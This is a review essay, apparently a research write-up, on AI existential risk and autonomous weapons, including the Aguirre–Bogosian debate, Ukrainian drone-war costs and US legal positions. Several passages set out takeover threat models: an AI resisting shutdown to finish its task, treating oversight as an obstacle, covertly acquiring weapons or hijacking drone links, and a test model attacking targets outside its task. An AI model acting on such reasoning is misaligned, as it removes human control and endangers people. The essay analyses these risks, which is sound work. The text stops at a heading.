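Some forecasts made in 2026 are much earlier than Del Monte's 2040 to 2050, and others are about the same. In July 2026, the date on the forecasting site Metaculus for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. Both medians assume that such AI arrives before 2100. The two sources define general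 AI differently, and they are compared with Del Monte's 2040 to 2050 because none of their dates is for superintelligence.

Del Monte's dates leave at least 20 years after that for superintelligence to arrive. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that it could happen much faster, because a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". Vold and Harris discuss several things that might prevent this. Every kind of intelligence might run into a "wall of complexity", as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has speculated. The gains from each improvement might also shrink, or the necessary resources might run out. Vold and Harris find none of these obstacles decisive and conclude that an explosion is possible but not inevitable. Del Monte's argument doesn't strictly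 require one, since human engineers have their own reasons to keep improving AI.

### Hostility is not required

Del Monte's version is weakest at step 3. Eardley complained in *Book Review* that Del Monte often contradicts himself about what an AI would want, because he cannot possibly know. Human history is also an odd reason for a machine to fear people, since it contains a great deal of cooperation as well as war. A machine that wanted to keep running would have more direct reason to fear its operators' ability to switch it off.

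Vold and Harris reconstruct a more careful version of the argument, which doesn't assume that AI has an instinct for survival. In rough outline, someone could build an AI with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and people might then be unable to control it. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so the AI's goals might conflict with human values. Almost any goal also gives a system reasons to pursue certain subgoals, such as acquiring resources, which can bring it into conflict with people.

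Self-preservation can be one more subgoal in this version. A system that has to finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish the task afterwards. It doesn't have to be conscious, feel fear or hate anyone. Stephen Hawking, whom Vold and Harris quote, compared humanity's position to that of ants whose anthill stands where someone wants to build a hydroelectric scheme. The paper *Extinction of the human species* similarly describes a system that treats human oversight as an obstacle and causes extinction by altering the environment on a large scale, indifferent to whether people survive.

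For a military example, suppose a government orders a superintelligence to make sure that no enemy can ever threaten the country again. Taken literally, the order could never be completed, because any independent state might become a threat some day. So might the government itself, if it could later cancel the order. A loyal system with a badly worded goal could therefore end up fighting much the same war as the frightened system Del Monte describes.

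This is the strongest form of the view, but it has weak points. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has argued that a superintelligence would be better than people at moral thinking and therefore benevolent. Vold and Harris answer with David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be done from facts alone, so a machine might fully understand what people value and still pursue something else. Their answer shows that a highly intelligent machine could have harmful goals, but not how often one would.

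The argument's examples are another weakness. The best known is Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns the Earth's resources into paperclips, and Vold and Harris concede that such stories tempt readers to dismiss the whole argument as science fiction. Real AI systems have maximised their scores in ways their makers did not intend, and in British tests GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task. It is uncertain how much such cases reveal about far more capable systems.

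The conclusion is also modest, because it states only that people could build an AI that threatens humanity's existence. Vold and Harris call this a very low-probability risk that depends heavily on the system's goals and how much of the world it could change. They offer no calculation for that probability, so it is only their impression.

They are less convincing about deliberate extermination. They suggest that a machine that wiped out humanity to prevent interference would need something like consciousness or strong intentionality. This fits badly with their own account of subgoals. If a system can seek resources without being conscious, it is hard to see why it would need consciousness to plan to remove an opponent, which a chess program does without it on a much smaller scale.

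### Whether arming a superintelligence adds to the danger

Vold and Harris doubt that autonomous weapons create a separate route to extinction. They consider AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's scenario in which killer drones somehow learn to operate independently of their controllers and destroy humanity. If someone has hacked the drones, the danger comes from a malicious person. If the drones have malfunctioned, they would also have to improve themselves rapidly and develop harmful goals before they could threaten everyone, which is the control problem again. Vold and Harris still accept that an accident does more harm when the system has more control over weapons.

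In *Limit intelligent weapons*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk, Pfeifer called weapons the most dangerous means of attack for a rogue AI and proposed that all countries limit the intelligence of their weapons. One commenter replied that giving an AI weapons never decides whether humanity survives and matters only for harm on a smaller scale. The commenter argued that if an AI misuses its weapons and its operators eventually stop it, it was never capable of killing everyone, although it may have caused a disaster, and that if they can never stop it, it could have obtained weapons without their help.

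Others added that weapons aren't even the most likely means. One pointed out that humans have driven many species extinct by taking their habitat, and only a small minority by hunting them. The same commenter thought launching a few nuclear weapons would backfire on a rogue AI, because people would probably unite and shut down the computers it ran on. An AI that gained economic and political power could instead proceed slowly, for example by converting farmland to other uses, and the people involved wouldn't need to realise where this was leading.

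Pfeifer answered that acting slowly puts an AI at a disadvantage, because social and economic changes take months or years and people have time to notice and respond, while weapons can destroy a city in a day. An AI without weapons would have to build them in a hidden factory or behind a shell company. Investigators might find either, and discovery becomes more likely as a secret operation grows larger and runs longer.

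This is a good reply to the dilemma, which treats being stoppable as a fixed property of the AI. Whether people can stop a system also depends on what it controls at the start. A system that needed two years to gain control of an arsenal secretly would probably fail if its operators were likely to catch it within one. It might succeed if a government gave it command of the armed forces on the first day. Weapons would make little difference to a machine so capable that nobody could ever catch it, and a weak one could cause only a limited disaster with them. For systems between these extremes, being armed could decide whether they take control, but nobody knows how wide that range is.

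Vold and Harris report an argument from Russell and the engineer Eric Drexler that a system narrower than a superintelligence could pose an existential risk if people gave it enough power over something critical, such as military decision-making. Such a system might be unable to acquire that power on its own, so the decision to grant it would matter a great deal.

According to Carayannis and Draper, developing AI for military purposes tends to produce a system optimised for winning wars rather than for cooperation or negotiation. Its owners would also find it harder to switch off, since a government that shut down the system running its defence in the middle of a war might lose the war. Shutting down a civilian superintelligence that began to behave strangely would not carry that risk.

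An AI might gain control of weapons even if no one deliberately arms it. The blog post *If you are worried about dangerous AI* calls for strict limits on remote-controlled weapons as well as autonomous ones, because future AI systems might be very good at hacking. In most of the debate about autonomous weapons, a remotely piloted drone is considered fully under human control, but an AI that could break into the control link could use the drone as a weapon.

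## The view that the danger comes before superintelligence

Some critics of AI weapons think it would be too late to start worrying when superintelligence arrives. Small drones that find and kill people would be dangerous enough if a government could buy hundreds of thousands of them. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, observe that this worry requires fewer assumptions about future technology than worrying about superintelligence.

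The physicist Anthony Aguirre made this case at length in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), written for the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. He addressed people who already worried about human extinction but thought autonomous weapons were a side issue. Aguirre claims that some of these weapons are a new kind of weapon of mass destruction, that autonomous weapons make large wars more likely, and that governing them would be practice for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. These claims are largely independent of each other.

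### What would make a drone a weapon of mass destruction

"Weapon of mass destruction" usually means a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Aguirre instead uses the term for any weapon that lets one person kill many people with very little supporting structure, such as an army. Guns, tanks and aircraft don't qualify, because the number of deaths they cause grows roughly in proportion to the number of people doing the killing. A leader who wants to massacre a city with rifles needs thousands of soldiers willing to fire them.

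Only some autonomous weapons meet this definition. Aguirre means small, cheap drones built to kill people, known as "slaughterbots" after a film the institute released in 2017. He is less worried about weapons that attack crewed military vehicles, because their targets are more likely to be legitimate, and he would not restrict automatic missile defences. He excludes cyberweapons and decision-support systems from his argument.

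Aguirre thinks drones can count as weapons of mass destruction even though they would leave buildings standing and their owner could tell them to spare children or the wounded. A biological weapon that infected only people with certain genes would still count as one, and most people would find it more alarming than an indiscriminate one. He expects selectivity to make autonomous weapons more likely to be used, because an attacker could take over an undamaged city and might feel fewer qualms about killing a chosen group.

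The definition covers using the weapon but not making it. Although one person might launch a swarm, many people would have to design, build and store it first. The same is true of nuclear weapons, so the comparison still holds, but the need for so many people makes governments the likely owners.

### The estimate of $400 a death

Aguirre supports the comparison with a short calculation.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
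|---|---|---|
| Price of one drone | $100 | Assumption about near-future technology and mass production |
| Drones that kill their target | Half | Assumption |
| Cost of delivery | Doubles the total | Assumption |
| Cost per death | $400 | $100 ÷ 0.5 × 2 |
| Cost of 100,000 deaths | $40 million | $400 × 100,000, for 200,000 drones |

Aguirre offers all three inputs as plausible assumptions, not measurements. The calculation also assumes that the 200,000th drone is as likely to succeed as the first, although people would react once an attack began. It leaves out the costs of development, intelligence and staff.

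The estimate depends heavily on these inputs. If one drone in ten succeeded instead of one in two, each death would cost $2,000, and killing 100,000 people would take a million drones and $200 million. If each drone also cost $1,000 instead of $200, the total would be $1 billion, 25 times the original estimate. Many states could still afford that, though almost no terrorist group could.

For comparison, Aguirre cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear explosion over central San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. He estimates that a warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of billions for development. He concludes that the swarm would be just as cost-effective and far cheaper to develop.

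*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) collects prices that are less favourable to drone swarms. An American B61 nuclear bomb costs an estimated $4.9 million, and a North Korean warhead between $18 million and $53 million. If each killed 200,000 people, the American bomb would cost about $25 per death and the North Korean warhead $90 to $265, not counting development or the aircraft or missile that carries them. A state that already has nuclear weapons would therefore save nothing by switching to drones. A state without them might save money, because it would avoid the development costs and would not need fissile material, which other governments watch closely.

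### Bogosian's reply

Kyle Bogosian had already argued in an earlier post that people should not put effort into stopping these weapons. In the comments under Aguirre's post, he raised several practical objections to the picture of a city under attack:

- Range: drones costing $100 could fly only about 100 metres. The longest-range consumer models managed one to eight kilometres, but they cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and carried no weapon.
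- Warning: at perhaps 20 kilometres an hour, a swarm would need half an hour to cover a radius of 10 kilometres. People would hear the first explosions, and the alarm would spread by phone.
- Shelter: most people are indoors or in vehicles at any given moment, and the rest would only have to stay under cover until the batteries ran out.
- Countermeasures: a city that expected such attacks could put light covers over pavements and install defensive drones or guns in crowded places.
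- Industrial scale: building hundreds of thousands of killing machines is a large manufacturing project, which Bogosian thought beyond any group that was not a state.

He added that three years had passed since the slaughterbots film and nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly, which suggested that they were neither easy to build nor very useful.

Aguirre answered that Bogosian was imagining steady progress in defence and very little in offence, and cited the Turkish Kargu drone as evidence that such weapons were already on their way. Even if the defences worked, he said, covering every street and public square with them would be expensive and frightening. Bogosian replied that anyone who imagines better attackers should imagine better defenders too.

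Aguirre and Bogosian disagreed less about terrorism than their exchange suggests. Aguirre agreed that small states making or buying these weapons were a far greater risk than a terrorist group building its own, although he thought a state's weapons could later pass to such a group. Bogosian's point about industrial scale is therefore a good argument against the most popular fear, a terrorist with a container full of drones, but a weak one against the fear of a hostile government.

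His other objections affect how many people would die more than whether anyone would. As an attack went on, people would be warned and take shelter, so the success rate would fall, whereas Aguirre's calculation assumes a constant rate. An attack planned to kill 100,000 people might kill 5,000 before the streets emptied, which would still be a massacre but not comparable to a nuclear strike.

### From one city to a global catastrophe

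Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future. They define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world, within a period of minutes to several years.

One of their reasons is production. They cite a 2019 estimate that armed forces worldwide would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. On Aguirre's assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones. Consumers bought about five million drones in 2020, so the factories existed, but a large part of that industry would have had to switch to making weapons.

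Size is another barrier. Aguirre suggests that drones might shrink to the size of gnats, with millions fitting into a suitcase. Maas and colleagues doubt that anything so small could do much more than reconnaissance, because its power, range, computing and payload would be limited. But a drone large enough to kill at a useful distance is harder to make and move in huge numbers.

States may also lack a motive to build an enormous swarm, since those most able to do so mostly have more destructive weapons already. Maas and colleagues quote the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who thought swarms could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not most modern nuclear weapons. They infer that armed forces might supplement their nuclear deterrents with swarms rather than replace them.

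They list ways these barriers could fall. Prices might drop, or a state preparing to fight an equally powerful one might decide that swarms would give it a decisive edge and expand production quickly. In 2020 the US Navy was already discussing how to deal with "super swarms" of up to a million drones. Alexey Turchin, whom they also cite, thought swarms could become a global catastrophic risk only if more advanced AI arrives late, drones become extremely cheap (he suggested less than a dollar each), defences lag behind, and armed forces adopt swarms as a strategic offensive weapon. Even then he did not expect them to threaten human existence.

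Aguirre does not really disagree. When asked in the comments how autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe, he said they would do so mainly by escalation to nuclear war, at least in the medium term and unless they could reproduce themselves. His mass-casualty argument is thus about the destruction of cities, and he doesn't rely on it to show a risk to humanity as a whole.

### What the drone war has shown

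All these arguments either date from before drones came to dominate the front in Ukraine or use little evidence from the war. The war has since tested several of them, but not the central one.

Aguirre's cost figure looks much closer to the truth than he might have expected. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that killing one Russian soldier costs $878 in equipment (Mazurenko, 2026, *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says*). Three months later he gave an average of $918 over the past year (RBC-Ukraine, 2026, *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs*). In *What happens when war gets automated?*, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, compared such figures with Aguirre's $400 and judged that Ukraine's drones were "almost there".

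That comparison is weaker than it looks. The commander of the drone forces has an incentive to present them as cheap, and his figure leaves out the wages and training of their crews. The figure may also cover wounded men as well as dead ones. United24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, gives almost the same amount, $882, as the cost of a confirmed strike on personnel, and says the force struck 10,581 Russian troops in April 2026. Charter97's *How Much Does It Cost Ukraine To Eliminate A Single Russian Occupier?* (2026) reports 50,900 soldiers "killed" in the first five months of the year, or about 10,200 a month. These monthly totals are so close that they probably come from one tally, which would then include wounded men. Kabachynskyi explains that a similar count for December 2025 covered soldiers killed or too badly wounded to return. If only half of those struck had died, each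 death would have cost about $1,800.

The people being attacked differ too. Soldiers at the front are spread out, dug in and expecting drones, so an unprepared crowd would probably be cheaper to attack. These differences also mean that we can't infer from Ukraine how much it would cost to attack a defended city.

*Scaling to autonomous war drones* puts the Ukrainian cost at around $1,650 in 2024 and $878 to $1,000 in 2026. If that trend continued to 2030, the cost would be $270 to $400, at or below Aguirre's number. But the article calls this an aggressive scenario, since it extrapolates from two years of estimates without accounting for what the other side will do. Jamming, nets, dispersed troops and counter-drone systems could all raise the cost again.

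The production barrier now looks much weaker. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024. That is about as many as Aguirre's assumptions require for a million deaths, and a thousand times the number of attack drones that the 2019 forecast expected the whole world to buy in ten years. The forecast left out small, cheap aircraft adapted for war. Very few of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance that year, and building them took a whole country's wartime effort, but a large state could now clearly make that many.

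Range has also improved. According to OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, Ukraine's "Drone Line" project aims to create a "kill zone" 10 to 15 kilometres deep, well beyond the range of the consumer drones Bogosian described. But range still costs money, as he argued, and nothing suggests that a drone able to fly that far and kill someone costs $100.

The evidence on defence is mixed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a Ukrainian account that Russian forces pulled their equipment back from the front because drones were destroying it so quickly, and relied more on small groups of infantry. This fits Bogosian's expectation that people under attack change their behaviour. But Ukraine adapted in turn, doubling the points its units earn for killing or gravely wounding a soldier, and used its drones against the infantry. Dispersal and shelter made targets smaller and harder to find, but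 did not stop the killing.

Aguirre's definition depends on the idea that one person could kill thousands without an army, and the war in Ukraine offers least support for that idea. Ukraine needs a large organisation to kill with drones. OSW counts more than 60 dedicated drone formations, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s $880M Drone Line* reports over 1,000 drone crews at the front. At Charter97's average of 337 soldiers a day, the Unmanned Systems Forces would need about ten months to reach 100,000, the number that Aguirre's swarm would kill in one attack.

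There has been some movement in his direction, however. RBC-Ukraine says the Unmanned Systems Forces make up about 2.5 percent of Ukraine's military and cause a third of Russian losses. If both figures are right, far fewer people can now do the same amount of killing, although other units help by finding targets and holding the line. A pilot still flies most drones for most of the way. Software that chose targets reliably would remove the need for one, and the Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia used an early, inaccurate version of such software.

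Forecasters seem to expect attacks outside war, but on a much smaller scale. Founders Pledge cites a Metaculus forecast of a 75 percent chance that slaughterbots will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. Fifty deaths would be a serious terrorist attack, but Aguirre's example involves 2,000 times as many.

### Whether autonomous weapons make large wars likelier

Aguirre gives several reasons to expect autonomous weapons to lead to more war. They would make assassination and terrorism technically easier, less dangerous for the attacker and less morally troubling to carry out, and states often react violently to such attacks. They would let governments strike abroad without risking their own people. They could also erase the advantage that the strongest armed forces have built up over decades, since software changes faster than ships and aircraft. Aguirre worries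 most about accidental escalation, in which opposing systems respond to each other too fast for people to intervene.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the initial casualties of an offensive war, and so makes the war politically easier to wage. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* likewise treats these weapons mainly as something that could worsen other dangers, including war between great powers.

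Bogosian doubts that governments go to war much more readily when their weapons become more precise, because they decide mainly based on national interest. He also argues that clashes could become more frequent while killing fewer people. If two countries' drones shoot each other down over a disputed border, nobody dies, and both governments may find it easier to back away. By his estimate, state-based conflicts killed about 87,000 people a year at the time, and if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save some 650,000 lives over three decades.

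He also noticed a tension between Aguirre's claims about anonymity and escalation. Aguirre says attackers will like autonomous weapons partly because victims won't know who sent them, but a victim who doesn't know whom to blame can't immediately retaliate, which should slow escalation. The claims can be true of different situations, such as an anonymous assassination and an open confrontation between two fleets, but they shouldn't be added together as if every attack carried both risks.

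Aguirre conceded that the effect on small wars is hard to predict. His case depends on the largest wars, since he calculates that even a modest rise in the chance of nuclear war would cause more deaths than automation could prevent. Bogosian eventually accepted that this risk mattered much more than the direct effects they had been debating, though he thought Aguirre's assumed increase of a tenth was too pessimistic. The war in Ukraine shows how drones change a war already under way, but it can't show whether AI-guided drones make countries more likely to start one, because Russia invaded before either side had many of them.

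### Governing weapons as a rehearsal for governing AI

The rehearsal argument does not depend on any estimate of deaths. Aguirre lists seven parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI. In both, competitors have a natural and dangerous incentive to race, governments and armed forces are likely to be involved, and secrecy hinders agreement. Both make it hard to assign responsibility for a machine's actions, and both could behave unpredictably or escape control. The source of danger in both also shifts from incompetence in early versions to competence in later ones.

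He reasons that if governments could agree on limits for autonomous weapons, they would gain experience, institutions and a precedent for harder agreements. International bodies that deal with AI, such as the OECD, leave out military questions to make agreement easier, so they get no practice with the questions of national power that would dominate a race to AGI.

Aguirre also thought this was the easiest place to start. Most AI researchers opposed an arms race in autonomous weapons. In one survey, commissioned by a campaign against the weapons, 61 percent of the public opposed their use and 22 percent supported it. Few companies were making money from the kinds of weapons a treaty would ban.

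Bogosian thought civilian AI or supercomputing would be easier to regulate than weapons, because defence companies and fears about national security would obstruct limits on weapons. He predicted that agreement would become harder as the weapons became more useful in battle. Aguirre replied that people would learn little from an easy agreement, since the aim was to show that governments can accept limits on something their armed forces care about. Bogosian also doubted that anyone had learned much about AGI from the landmine treaty, while Aguirre preferred the comparison with biological weapons.

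Bogosian's prediction has held up well. Autonomous weapons had little proven military value in 2020, but in 2026 the armed forces of both Ukraine and Russia want more autonomy in their drones. A treaty would now be much harder to get, but it would also be a more realistic rehearsal than the one Aguirre had in mind.

#### Would the lessons carry over?

Some of the parallels are looser than Aguirre's list suggests. He calls military involvement inevitable for autonomous weapons but only possible for AGI. If a company builds the first AGI to do research or sell services, a treaty between armed forces might not apply to it. His proposal also leaves out cyberweapons, where general-purpose models already come closest to being weapons. Inspectors would also have to look for different things in each case. Maas and colleagues note that training the most advanced AI takes increasingly large amounts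 of computing hardware, whereas the software that guides a drone runs on a cheap chip.

Political lessons would probably carry over better than technical ones. One commenter pointed out that competitors can race even when they all know they would be better off cooperating, because none can trust the others to stop, and Aguirre agreed. Governments would therefore need to practise building arrangements that make such trust reasonable. These arrangements might be useful for AGI even if inspectors were examining completely different objects.

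Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has since brought the two subjects together without a treaty. The company had refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and that the company challenged the label in court. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare* also describes the conflict as one over autonomous weapons and surveillance. The dispute supports Aguirre's view that arguments about weapons and about general AI would involve the same governments and pressures. It is less encouraging as a rehearsal, because the limit was one company's policy, and the government responded by punishing the company and turning to its competitors.

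#### Would a ban prevent useful learning?

Bogosian's most interesting objection is that the world would learn from a complete ban on autonomous weapons how to prohibit AGI, and would miss a chance to learn how to develop it safely and responsibly. Armed forces that build these weapons have to work out how a machine should behave when lives depend on it, and he expects AGI to face such decisions eventually.

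Aguirre replied that hardly anyone was asking for a complete ban. He wanted to prohibit particular classes of weapon, starting with slaughterbots, and to leave defensive and non-lethal systems available for engineers to learn from. Governments could also practise deciding what to delegate to machines in other areas, such as the courts.

This answers most of the objection, but some learning would be lost. Aguirre suggests that a weapon able to obey the laws of war might need something close to AGI, because it would have to judge who is a legitimate target in confusing situations. The weapons he most wants to ban would have to make that judgment constantly, while a missile-defence gun or an unarmed robot rarely does. Engineers could still study much of the problem in simulations or with systems that only advise a person.

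## The view that weapons AI can keep improving safely

Bogosian's replies to Aguirre are part of a broader argument that autonomous weapons are more likely to do good than harm, although he is unsure enough to accept that a reasonable person could be neutral. In his view, armed forces already have the safeguards they need. They test weapons, issue rules of engagement and punish people who break them, and these practices should keep working as weapons become more intelligent. Bogosian had served in an artillery unit, and when he first wrote on the subject, he disclosed that he was starting work on a research proposal for the US Army.

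### Why armies reject unreliable weapons

An army has selfish reasons to refuse a weapon that attacks the wrong people. Bogosian gives the example of a machine that can't distinguish friendly uniforms from enemy ones. It would shoot its own side, so no army would field it. A machine that can distinguish them should also be able to distinguish enemy uniforms from civilian clothes, so a weapon good enough for the army should be reasonably safe for bystanders.

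Bogosian reasons similarly about common sense. Critics fear that a narrow AI might fight well but act foolishly in situations its makers didn't foresee. He answers that common sense is useful in battle too, so a machine without it may never become good enough to deploy.

The argument from uniforms to civilians has a gap, because an army can also protect its own troops by sending the weapon to places where it has none. The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was well behind the front, where it hardly needed to recognise Russian soldiers. Bogosian accepts that fighters without uniforms are a further problem, and thinks armies should not use autonomous weapons against insurgents living among civilians until AI is very competent.

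Armies also lower their standards under pressure. Boyd and colleagues expect them to make hard choices about human control based on how severe the threats to their security are. An army that is losing a war may accept an error rate it would reject in peacetime.

Bogosian grants that less professional armies care less about civilians, but he thinks they have the most to gain from replacing undisciplined soldiers with controllable machines. That is true when soldiers abuse civilians against orders, but if their commanders want the abuse, controllable machines will carry it out more reliably than reluctant conscripts.

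### Machines that follow rules

Soldiers sometimes commit atrocities because they are angry, exhausted or vengeful, and machines are none of these. Bogosian adds that rape has caused much of the suffering in many mass killings by governments, and a machine has no desire to commit it. A government could also set the machines' rules centrally, whereas people's ethical views are hard to inspect and slow to change. He concedes that machines may cope badly with unusual situations that the rules don't cover, but he considers these rare.

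Some critics say that killing through a machine is psychologically easier. Bogosian thinks that machines replace the infantryman, so the proper comparison is between a commander who sends infantry and one who sends machines, and that both are about equally distant from the killing.

His comparison leaves out what the infantryman sees and might later report. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that with fewer people on the battlefield, governments can more easily hide war crimes from the public and even from civilian leaders. The United States argued in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General that autonomous weapons could instead improve accountability, because they can automatically log everything they do. Logs would be better evidence than a frightened soldier's memory if somebody outside the chain of command can read them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would put independent observers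 in the command centres for this reason.

The American submission also describes how AI might spare civilians. Software can combine data from several sensors to identify a target more accurately, then choose an aim point and angle of attack that do less damage around it. Autonomous systems may also give a commander more time to watch a situation before ordering a strike, presumably because no soldier's life depends on shooting first. These mechanisms are plausible, but a commander could equally use the greater efficiency to attack more targets.

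### Who answers for a mistake

Opponents often say that nobody would be responsible if an autonomous weapon killed the wrong people. Bogosian thinks there would be plenty of candidates:

- the commander who authorised the weapon in a place where it wasn't worth the risk
- the officer who used it without proper precautions
- the maintenance crew that missed a defect
- the procurement team that wrote bad requirements or failed to check that the weapon met them
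- the manufacturer that sold something worse than it had promised.

Armies already spread responsibility in this way. When a private shoots a civilian, the blame often falls on an officer or sergeant. Bogosian describes an artillery strike in which an observer requests fire, a separate centre checks the coordinates and a gun crew shoots. Each person follows a procedure, and nobody stops to consider whether the killing is moral.

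Boyd and colleagues develop the idea by following a weapon through its life. People have the most control while they are deciding what to build and the least once the weapon is operating. Armed forces could investigate autonomous weapons the way investigators examine plane crashes. They ask whether the pilot or the equipment failed, then work back through the records to whoever trained the pilot or made the faulty part.

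Having many people to blame doesn't guarantee that any of them will be punished. One commenter reminded Bogosian that cluster bombs in Laos and Agent Orange in Vietnam had led to no major trials. He replied that armies evidently escape punishment already, so critics have to show that machines would make this worse. The reply is fair, but it weakens his own case, which depends on punishment to keep armies careful.

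### Whether existing law is enough

The US government holds that states need no new treaty on autonomous weapons because international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, already covers them. Its diplomats called that law a "robust and appropriate framework" in a 2017 working paper.

The legal argument rests on the premise that the law binds people and states, not machines. A commander must direct attacks at military targets, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. These duties are the same whether the commander uses a rifle or a swarm, so an autonomous weapon doesn't have to understand proportionality any more than a rifle does. The 2024 submission adds that the law may even encourage autonomous weapons where they are more precise than the alternatives. A ban on new "smart" weapons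 could leave armies with "dumb" ones that kill more civilians.

The United States has also proposed, with six other governments, draft articles that spell out what the law requires. Under these articles, nobody could design an autonomous weapon to target civilians, or one whose commanders and operators would not be responsible for its attacks. Commanders could rely on the software only in good faith and with due diligence, considering how well they expect it to perform, what else they could use and how urgent the situation is.

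Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, quotes the most recent version of the argument, from a US government working paper of 4 November 2026. The government wrote that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that experience shows they can reduce the risk to civilians when armed forces use them appropriately. But the long-serving examples it usually cites, such as Phalanx, Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system, mainly shoot down missiles and aircraft, so their decades of success are little evidence about a weapon that searches a city for people.

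The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of an autonomous weapon will probably not know whom or what it will strike, or when and where. If so, commanders could lack the information they need to obey the rules, even if the rules themselves are adequate.

American officials prefer to talk about human judgment rather than control, because a person can control a weapon without exercising judgment. The 2024 submission gives the example of an operator who controls every function of a weapon but approves each recommended strike by reflex. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes a similar problem in Gaza. Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed people as targets, reportedly had an error rate of 10 percent, and operators often spent about 20 seconds on each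 name. The case shows a human decision becoming a formality under a heavy workload, even though humanitarian law applied. It doesn't show how US forces would behave, because Lavender is a decision-support system and Israel's rules differ from American ones.

Russia also says that existing law suffices, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. So two governments can agree on the rules but differ greatly in how carefully they test weapons and punish violations. American policy requires realistic tests against an adapting enemy, and monitoring after a weapon enters service, but it doesn't bind other countries. The United States accepts in its submission that a state could cause unintended escalation by designing or testing autonomous weapons carelessly.

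A treaty wouldn't automatically fix this. Boyd and colleagues recall that governments banned expanding bullets in 1899, and that many colonial powers then claimed the ban covered only wars between European nations. Without verification and enforcement, a new rule could fail as the old ones did.

### The argument from deterrence

American delegates also warned repeatedly, up to March 2026, that fixed standards of human control could weaken their forces against adversaries who accept no such limits, according to the Lieber Institute. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports a similar warning from Secretary of State Marco Rubio against "quoting laws to men with swords", although he wasn't talking specifically about autonomous weapons.

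The reasoning is that if one side's machines react in seconds while the other side's wait for human approval, the slower side may lose, and a rival that expects to win is more likely to attack. Bogosian similarly argues that surprise attacks become riskier for an attacker who can't count on a slow human response. He also thinks campaigns against these weapons mostly influence Western democracies, so the campaigns could hold back the United States and its allies while making China and Russia more confident of winning the race and less interested in a treaty.

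Even Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept a version of this. They imagine an aggressive power refusing all limits and building autonomous forces that no conventional army, human-controlled machine or nuclear deterrent can counter. Other states might then need fully autonomous weapons of their own. The researchers treat this case as hypothetical, and in 2024 no country's defence depended mainly on such weapons.

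Deterrence may be a good reason to build a weapon, but it doesn't make the weapon safe. Every government can make the same argument, and a close race encourages developers to cut corners on safety. Bogosian concedes that an arms race would probably raise the risk of a disaster with AGI. He took some comfort in armed forces lagging behind universities and companies in AI research, but that is less reassuring now that the Pentagon buys general-purpose models directly from leading companies.

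### The objection that war becomes too cheap

Simmons-Edler and colleagues grant the optimists that autonomous weapons will obey basic military ethics and harm no more civilians than human soldiers do, though they think this assumption is probably too generous. They argue that wars could still become more frequent, because sending machines is politically easier than sending soldiers.

A strong country could invade a weak one with few deaths among its own soldiers and little protest at home. The weaker country, unable to inflict casualties on the battlefield, might turn to terrorism or assassination to deter the invader. Two equally strong countries might tolerate small clashes between machines that they would avoid if soldiers would die, and one of those clashes could grow into a larger war.

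Better engineering makes this problem worse, because a more capable machine can replace more soldiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore want armies to keep a substantial number of people on the battlefield and never deploy all-machine combat units.

Bogosian finds the argument suspiciously selective, because body armour, medics and small professional armies also reduce soldiers' deaths, yet nobody opposes them for making war easier. He notes that fear of casualties did little to prevent the invasions of Iraq and Afghanistan, although it made the long campaigns that followed harder to sustain. He considers such stabilising missions good at least half the time, so he doesn't think a greater willingness to fight them would necessarily be bad. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that after twenty years of war and 38,000 civilian deaths in Afghanistan, the Taliban still controlled half the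 country (they took the rest in 2021).

The comparison with body armour is helpful but incomplete. Armour reduces casualties, but a government that invades another country still has to expect some. Full automation might eliminate almost all casualties for one side, which could change the politics of an invasion much more.

Bogosian also notes that remote-controlled vehicles would lower the cost of war just as much as autonomous ones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues largely agree, since they expect this effect wherever machines replace people on the battlefield, even under strict human control. A ban on autonomy alone would therefore not solve much of the problem they describe, though an army would need far more operators to fight a large war remotely without autonomy.

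### How many more wars would cancel the gain

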